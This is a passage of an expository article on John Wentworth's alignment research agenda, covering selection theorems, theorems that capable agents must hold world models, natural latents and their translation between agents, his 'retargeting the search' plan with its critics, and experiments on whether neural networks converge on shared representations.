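A smaller determinant therefore means a broader peak. With a = b = 2, raising c from 0 to 1.5 cuts the determinant from 4 to 1.75 and increases the ellipse's area by about 51%. The ellipse narrows in one direction but stretches more in the other.

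When commenters pointed this out, Wentworth admitted that he had plausibly made a sign error and that the argument might be exactly wrong. He had pictured long, narrow peaks as having little volume, and suspected that he had held the wrong quantities fixed. A commenter suggested using the inverse matrix, whose determinant does grow with the breadth of the peak.

This repairs the sign, but the conclusion now depends on which diagonal entries you hold fixed when comparing designs. The original diagonal entries measure how much performance falls when one parameter changes alone. The diagonal entries of the inverse measure how far a parameter can move if the others adjust to compensate. If you hold the inverse's entries fixed instead, the same degree of interaction shrinks the ellipse by about 34%. So the argument needs a reason to expect modular and non-modular designs to match on the second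 measure and not the first, and Wentworth's post doesn't give one.

His other arguments from broad peaks are also incomplete. One is that a module's internals can change in many ways without affecting what passes through its interface. A commenter objected that the same is true of an entire network, viewed as one big module. Wentworth would have to show that two small modules have more freedom than one large one, even though they must meet requirements in two places. Another argument is that most mutations in a modular system damage only one module. Wentworth called this one "more questionable", and confining the damage helps only if the system can cope without that module.

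The argument from robustness is stronger because it has some experimental support. In simulations of evolution, goals that vary in a modular way produce modular systems. The argument also fits Steiner's suggestion that modules let small mutations produce large, useful changes in an organism, such as an added body segment, which would help it respond to new environments. But Wentworth knew of no general theorem behind the simulation results, and the simulations assume that the environment itself varies in a modular way.

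Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq took up the problem at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as their mentor. In a sequence of posts also titled *Selection Theorems*, they reviewed the biological theories and discussed how to define modularity. With only one person coding experiments, they soon had more ideas than they could test, so they published a list of ten for others to try.

### How other researchers judged the programme

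Rohin Shah, who summarised the original post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the programme could plausibly improve our understanding of agency and of how to infer human values. He was more excited about studying particular routes to AGI, but considered selection theorems more useful than other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed. He also stressed that coherence arguments imply little about an AI's behaviour without a further assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

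Shah asked how such theorems would solve alignment if alignment turned out to be a real problem. Wentworth answered that they would supply the missing assumptions for learning human values, and that researchers could use them to work out what to look for when checking a trained system for inner agents. His answer relied largely on theorems that did not yet exist.

Later reviews of *Selection Theorems* were mixed. Vika praised the programme as directly applicable to machine learning. DragonGod found it the most promising approach of its type but doubted that "agent" was the right concept, because a language model trained only to predict text may not be an agent. About two years after the post, Thomas Kwa wrote that he hadn't seen much research into selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

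### Proofs that capable agents need world models

The strongest later results concern world models. They improve on the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, which shows that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. This is weaker than the common reading, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, because a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify.

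Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem avoids this by giving the agent information in two stages. The agent first sees data X about a hidden state S and stores a summary M, then receives the further information Y that it needs to choose an action. If Y can change the task in enough ways, the smallest summary that still permits the best results is equivalent to the full distribution P(S|X). For example, an agent that expects an even-odds bet on rain only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not, but if the odds could be anything, it needs to remember the probability. Wentworth admitted that this memory bottleneck was somewhat artificial.

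Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, replaced the bottleneck with a requirement that the agent perform well when the environment changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a hidden switch is on, and the switch has a 0.2 chance of being on. The agent guesses "off". Someone then forces the switch on with probability q and tells the agent the value of q. The chance that the switch is on becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at that point can calculate the original 0.2.

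Richens and Everitt extended this method to whole networks of causes. In almost all environments, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local changes to the variables, its choices reveal the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by up to δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missed. The proof requires the agent to perform well under a very large set of changes and assumes that its decision doesn't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that the second restriction can be removed.

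Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. For every goal made of up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

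√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals for n tries of an action: getting a certain result at most r times, or getting it more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often it should expect that result.

With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is about 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent may not know that the rare event can happen. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act optimally without having learned any of the probabilities.

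Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method recovered the transitions with low average error. Both papers cite Wentworth on the weakness of the original Good Regulator theorem, but the citations don't mean that his programme prompted the papers.

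*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explicitly credits Wentworth for the idea of a selection theorem. It requires good performance only on average, and allows agents that choose at random. The basic step in the argument limits how often an agent can bet the wrong way on an event. If the event has a 75% chance and the agent's success rate is within 2% of the best possible, the agent can bet the wrong way at most 3% of the time. Under the weaker assumption of good average performance, lengthening the goals no longer pushes the guaranteed error towards zero, because a term proportional to the average shortfall remains.

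Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. Even-odds bets reveal only which outcome the agent should favour, as in the rain example. Bets at K different odds give an estimate of the probability, with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average shortfall. With ten different odds and perfect play, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. Agents that see only part of their environment also need memory. A guard looking at a closed door has to remember whether anyone locked it, because the door looks the same either way.

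Another of Nayebi's results concerns whether different minds converge on the same concepts. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember no distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories must be the same except for their labels. The second condition is strong, since real agents may remember many distinctions that no test requires.

These theorems still establish little about internal structure. Nayebi derives a form of "informational modularity" for tests that fall into separate blocks. This requires the agent's memory to keep the distinctions each block needs, but the memory could store them all mixed together. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but they do not show that the agent uses one to plan. In principle, a vast lookup table listing a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy their theorem, but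 it would contain no separate world model or search process of the kind Wentworth hoped to find.

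## How the agenda changed from 2022 to 2026

The summary that the Telephone Theorem describes depends on which layers you choose. Moving outwards from the middle of a gear gives one series of layers and moving along its axle gives another, and the theorem applies to each series separately. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, found a way to get one summary for every series. He started by observing that a good abstraction shows up in many places. You can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal, and once you know the speed, you can predict how the other patches move.

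To find what is redundant in this sense, you discard one variable's value, draw a new one from the probabilities the other variables imply, and repeat this with other variables. Whatever information about the starting values survives is redundant. Suppose the variables are a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, you can discard either one and recover it from the other, as often as you like. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 100 redraws almost no information about the original toss remains.

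By the Telephone Theorem, information that travels through many layers can be worked out from each of them. Discarding one variable can't destroy this information, because it can still be worked out from the rest of the system. So the redundant information includes everything that travels far in any direction, and distant parts of the system are independent given that information.

This argument works only for an infinitely large system, because in a finite one the redundant information drifts as well. Suppose a model contains the length of a stick and 10,000 measurements of it, each off by about 1 mm. Redrawing the length and then all the measurements shifts their average by about 0.014 mm. The average typically moves by 0.14 mm after 100 such rounds and by 14 mm after a million. With only four measurements, it typically moves by 7 mm after 100 rounds. Wentworth was aiming for "physics-level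 rigor" and left such questions about limits for a mathematician to settle.

In May 2023 he found a version that works for finite systems, published as *The Lightcone Theorem*. The redrawing process starts from a typical state of the system, X⁰, and runs for T rounds. Each round redraws some variables, no two of which are neighbours, using only the values of their neighbours. Given X⁰, any two parts of the final state that are at least 2T steps apart are exactly independent, because new randomness spreads by at most one neighbour per round. After T rounds, two such parts share only what they inherited from X⁰.

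Wentworth was surprised that the independence was exact. But X⁰ contains as many variables as the system itself. If T is 0, the summary is the whole system, so the theorem is trivial. A larger T removes more of X⁰, but the theorem then guarantees independence only between parts that are further apart. The theorem is useful for abstraction only if the surviving part of X⁰ is small, which the theorem doesn't show.

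### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a definition that needed neither resampling nor distance. It concerns latents, which are variables that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. They first set out the mathematics in a post, *Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in a paper also titled *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions, each up to a small error ε in bits:

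- Mediation: the parts are independent once you know Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε.
- Redundancy: each part determines Λ on its own, so H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε. Here H(Λ|X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X₁.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. You can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know the temperature, observing the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in another.

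We can quantify the errors using a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Once you know the bias, you can't learn anything about one batch from the other, so the mediation error is zero. If the bias is 0.7, an estimate from either batch will usually fall between about 0.67 and 0.73, so the bias is roughly redundant too.

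But no finite number of flips determines every digit of the bias, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error for a coarser fact, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half.

They then apply their first theorem: a latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The parts share information only through the mediator, so anything you can read off either part must also be in the mediator. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post by another author, gives a second proof. With errors, the remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the example, the bias therefore determines which side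 won the first batch to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.)

The winning side is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Rounding the bias to the nearest 0.01 would capture more of that information, but the two batches would often round to different values. In this example, you can't make both errors negligible at once.

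The bias comes closer to satisfying the looser version of redundancy in the earlier post, which only requires that ignoring one part of the data loses little information about Λ. Ignoring one of 1,000 flips loses about 0.0007 bits, although ignoring half of them loses about half a bit. You still can't replace the bias with the exact share of heads. If you know there were exactly 700 heads and you have seen 699 in the first 999 flips, you know the last flip was heads. Mediation therefore fails, because the flips are not independent given the exact share.

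Some systems have no useful natural latent. For example, two flips of a coin don't contain enough data to determine the bias that connects them.

### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

The main result of the 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

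If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the first theorem, Bob's latent determines it. The converse assumes that Bob's latent determines Alice's whichever valid latent he uses. He could use X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or equally X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In the new theorems, small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the conclusion. This matters because almost nothing in the real world meets the conditions exactly. An exact natural latent requires some quantity that you can compute perfectly from either part, but two chunks of gas will always give slightly different estimates of the temperature. Wentworth had considered approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, because allowing for errors in those arguments gave weak results.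 The bound on the error in the new theorems grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts.

Alice and Bob still have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the guarantee doesn't cover how hard the translation is to compute, so the reviewers' questions on both points remain open. It also doesn't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's informal reason to expect this is that a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts share, so a system with limited capacity would tend to use it.

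### From value learning to retargeting the search

Wentworth's plan for using the mathematics also changed. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he kept ambitious value learning as the long-term goal but no longer as the main target for early superhuman AI. He had doubted that corrigibility was a coherent concept, but a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, helped change his mind. If people want an AI that accepts correction, an AI that learns their values must learn this too, so value learning doesn't avoid the difficulty of defining corrigibility.

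Wentworth now wanted to find out which possible targets an AI's internal concepts can express naturally, and choose among those. He then hoped to find a general search process inside a powerful AI and point it at a suitable concept elsewhere in the same AI, a strategy he called retargeting the search. A traditional chess program, for example, has one routine that looks through possible moves and another that scores the resulting positions. If you reverse the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose. The theory of abstraction would help researchers check that the chosen concept matched the human one.

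This assumes that the AI has such a search process, separate from its goals. One critic argued that an AI that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with them. Changing how the AI chooses between those plans might do little if they all serve the old goal.

In 2022, Wentworth thought he was on schedule. He had privately guessed that the plan would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for putting them into practice. But the algorithms he had hoped to have by the middle of the year "basically didn't happen". He noted that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

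*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) explains why Wentworth kept working on abstraction even though his target had changed. He looks for obstacles that many plans share, since the plan that works will probably face them too. For example, people who study the insides of neural networks often assume that a single neuron, or a single direction in the network's activity, represents one concept, then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they chose the units themselves instead of discovering the ones the network uses.

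Wentworth had run into a similar problem with E. coli some years earlier. He took a set of equations for how the bacterium follows chemicals and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of the world. The search was mathematically easy, but its results were extremely unstable because his definition left too much open. He concluded that the definition was missing constraints that people rely on when they see something as an agent. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to real things around it.

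Wentworth hoped eventually to prove a "grand theorem" that certain structures inside any trained or evolved system come to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Selection theorems had been partly intended to show this. By 2023 he thought the best foundation for that work was singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model learns to the shape of the set of good solutions.

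### The attempt to build a product

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to put natural latents to practical use by building an image editor. The editor was meant to change the natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could make changes such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest method at every step, expecting to learn something useful even if it failed.

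The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He said that the results were about as good as those from his earlier success with a small image network trained on handwritten digits, but he was now aiming much higher. In the earlier work, he had only been trying to move anything in a natural way.

They then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A simulator that could automatically identify which large-scale quantities matter would be much faster than existing ones, and its accuracy would be easy to measure. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. They made more progress on theory. For example, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows how to construct a latent from a probability distribution so that its errors are within a bounded amount of the best possible.

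By then Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%", mainly because he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a paradigm. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. He also guessed that the excitement about AI models trained to reason at length was overblown. If so, he expected an AI winter within about a year, but none came.

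### The 2025 update and its critics

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (December 2025), Wentworth called natural latents a "foothold" on abstraction. He and Lorell had published more on them that year but were now mostly looking for the next foothold, and did not yet know what it would look like. He grouped the remaining work by its starting point.

"Territory-first" work starts from the physical world and looks for properties that make some summaries better than others. This is the approach behind both the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, and Wentworth listed several things it still lacks:

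- Representations. Natural latents specify what information a summary should contain, but not what form it should take. Wentworth wants to know, for instance, why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by wires.
- High-level laws. The theory might pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the important properties of a gas, but it can't yet derive the law that connects them.
- Sampling. Given the temperature, there is no general way to generate a realistic small patch of the system. The patch has to fit its surroundings, and someone would have to generate those first.

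In "mind-first" work, researchers would train several kinds of network on data from the physical world, look for what they represent in common, and use this to learn about the world's natural abstractions. Wentworth considered this side much less developed, though he thought singular learning theory gave the right mental picture. A commenter disagreed with the last point, because the basic theory describes a learner that can try every possible setting of the network. Real training moves in small steps, so it is very unlikely to find a solution whose 1,000 parts are useless until they are all in place, but it can find one built up from pieces that are each useful along the way.

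Another commenter offered a simpler explanation for the diagrams, which is that people can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would have too many arrows. If this is right, the boxes and wires partly reflect the limits of human minds, and a theory that starts from the physical world alone won't fully explain them.

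The commenter who doubted that an AI would share concepts such as love and humour also thought that sharing them would not be enough. How people's values develop as they learn and reflect may depend on how their minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind could start with the same concepts and develop different values. The commenter thought the AI would need an indirect target, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and doubted that it would form this concept without being taught it. Someone replied that building an AI with a humanlike mind would help it have human concepts but would not help people point it at them, which is a separate problem.

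The same commenter accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. The commenter also thought natural latents lumped together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and categories, such as trees. Another commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. Many separate ideas go into a strong economy, and the commenter expected the same of concepts. The gas and coin examples do little to answer this, because in both cases we knew the right summary before we had the theory.

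Retargeting the search prompted the longest argument. A commenter argued that a mind's values are spread messily across it, so no small edit could give it a precise new goal. Someone replied that people can plan for goals they don't hold, and that these plans are not much worse than usual. They added that anyone who solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones must also be able to redirect their thinking easily. The critic accepted this for short periods but doubted it for long ones, and gave the example of a clever person, alone on an island for 50 years, whose mind is edited so that they spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. The critic argued that this person would at some point ask why they were working on it, and that removing their ability to ask such questions would probably also ruin their ability to do mathematics. Wentworth's plan needs a lasting change of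 goal, so the difference between short and long periods is a serious problem for it.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Experiments on neural networks are relevant to the claim that different minds settle on the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence between AI systems.

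Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images to choose from.

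| Images and captions | Average overlap among the ten nearest | Average overlap for the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions, a vision model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption with another caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement stayed stable. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing even in the large collections.

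They also found that the improvement with more capable language models levels off for recent models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the improvement continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and images remains well below agreement within text or within images.

Networks with similar designs can look alike before they have learned anything about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same items identically.

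The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that transfers concepts from one network to another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated the change to a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They compared how 23 language models from five families arrange 1,456 words based on these changes. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average similarity in the later layers was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

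They then used one set of words to find a rotation from one model's internal space to another's, and tested it on words they had left out. The rotated directions steered the second model 92% as well as those from the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. In one case, they took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text and added it to another model's internal representation of a photo of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant.

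The method also worked on image classifiers trained without text. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. A direction from a language model usually raised the score of the correct object above almost all the others. The models' similar design alone can't explain this, because an untrained classifier has no direction for "elephant".

But people had chosen the classifiers' 1,000 categories and labelled the training images, so some of the agreement may come from human concepts built into the data. A stronger test of Wentworth's hypothesis would use networks that learn from physical systems without human labels, as his mind-first approach proposes. Koepke and colleagues' results don't directly refute the hypothesis either, because two models can contain the same information and still disagree about which images are most similar. Agreement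 on broad categories may still not be enough for alignment, because Goodhart's law applies wherever an AI's version of a concept differs from ours.
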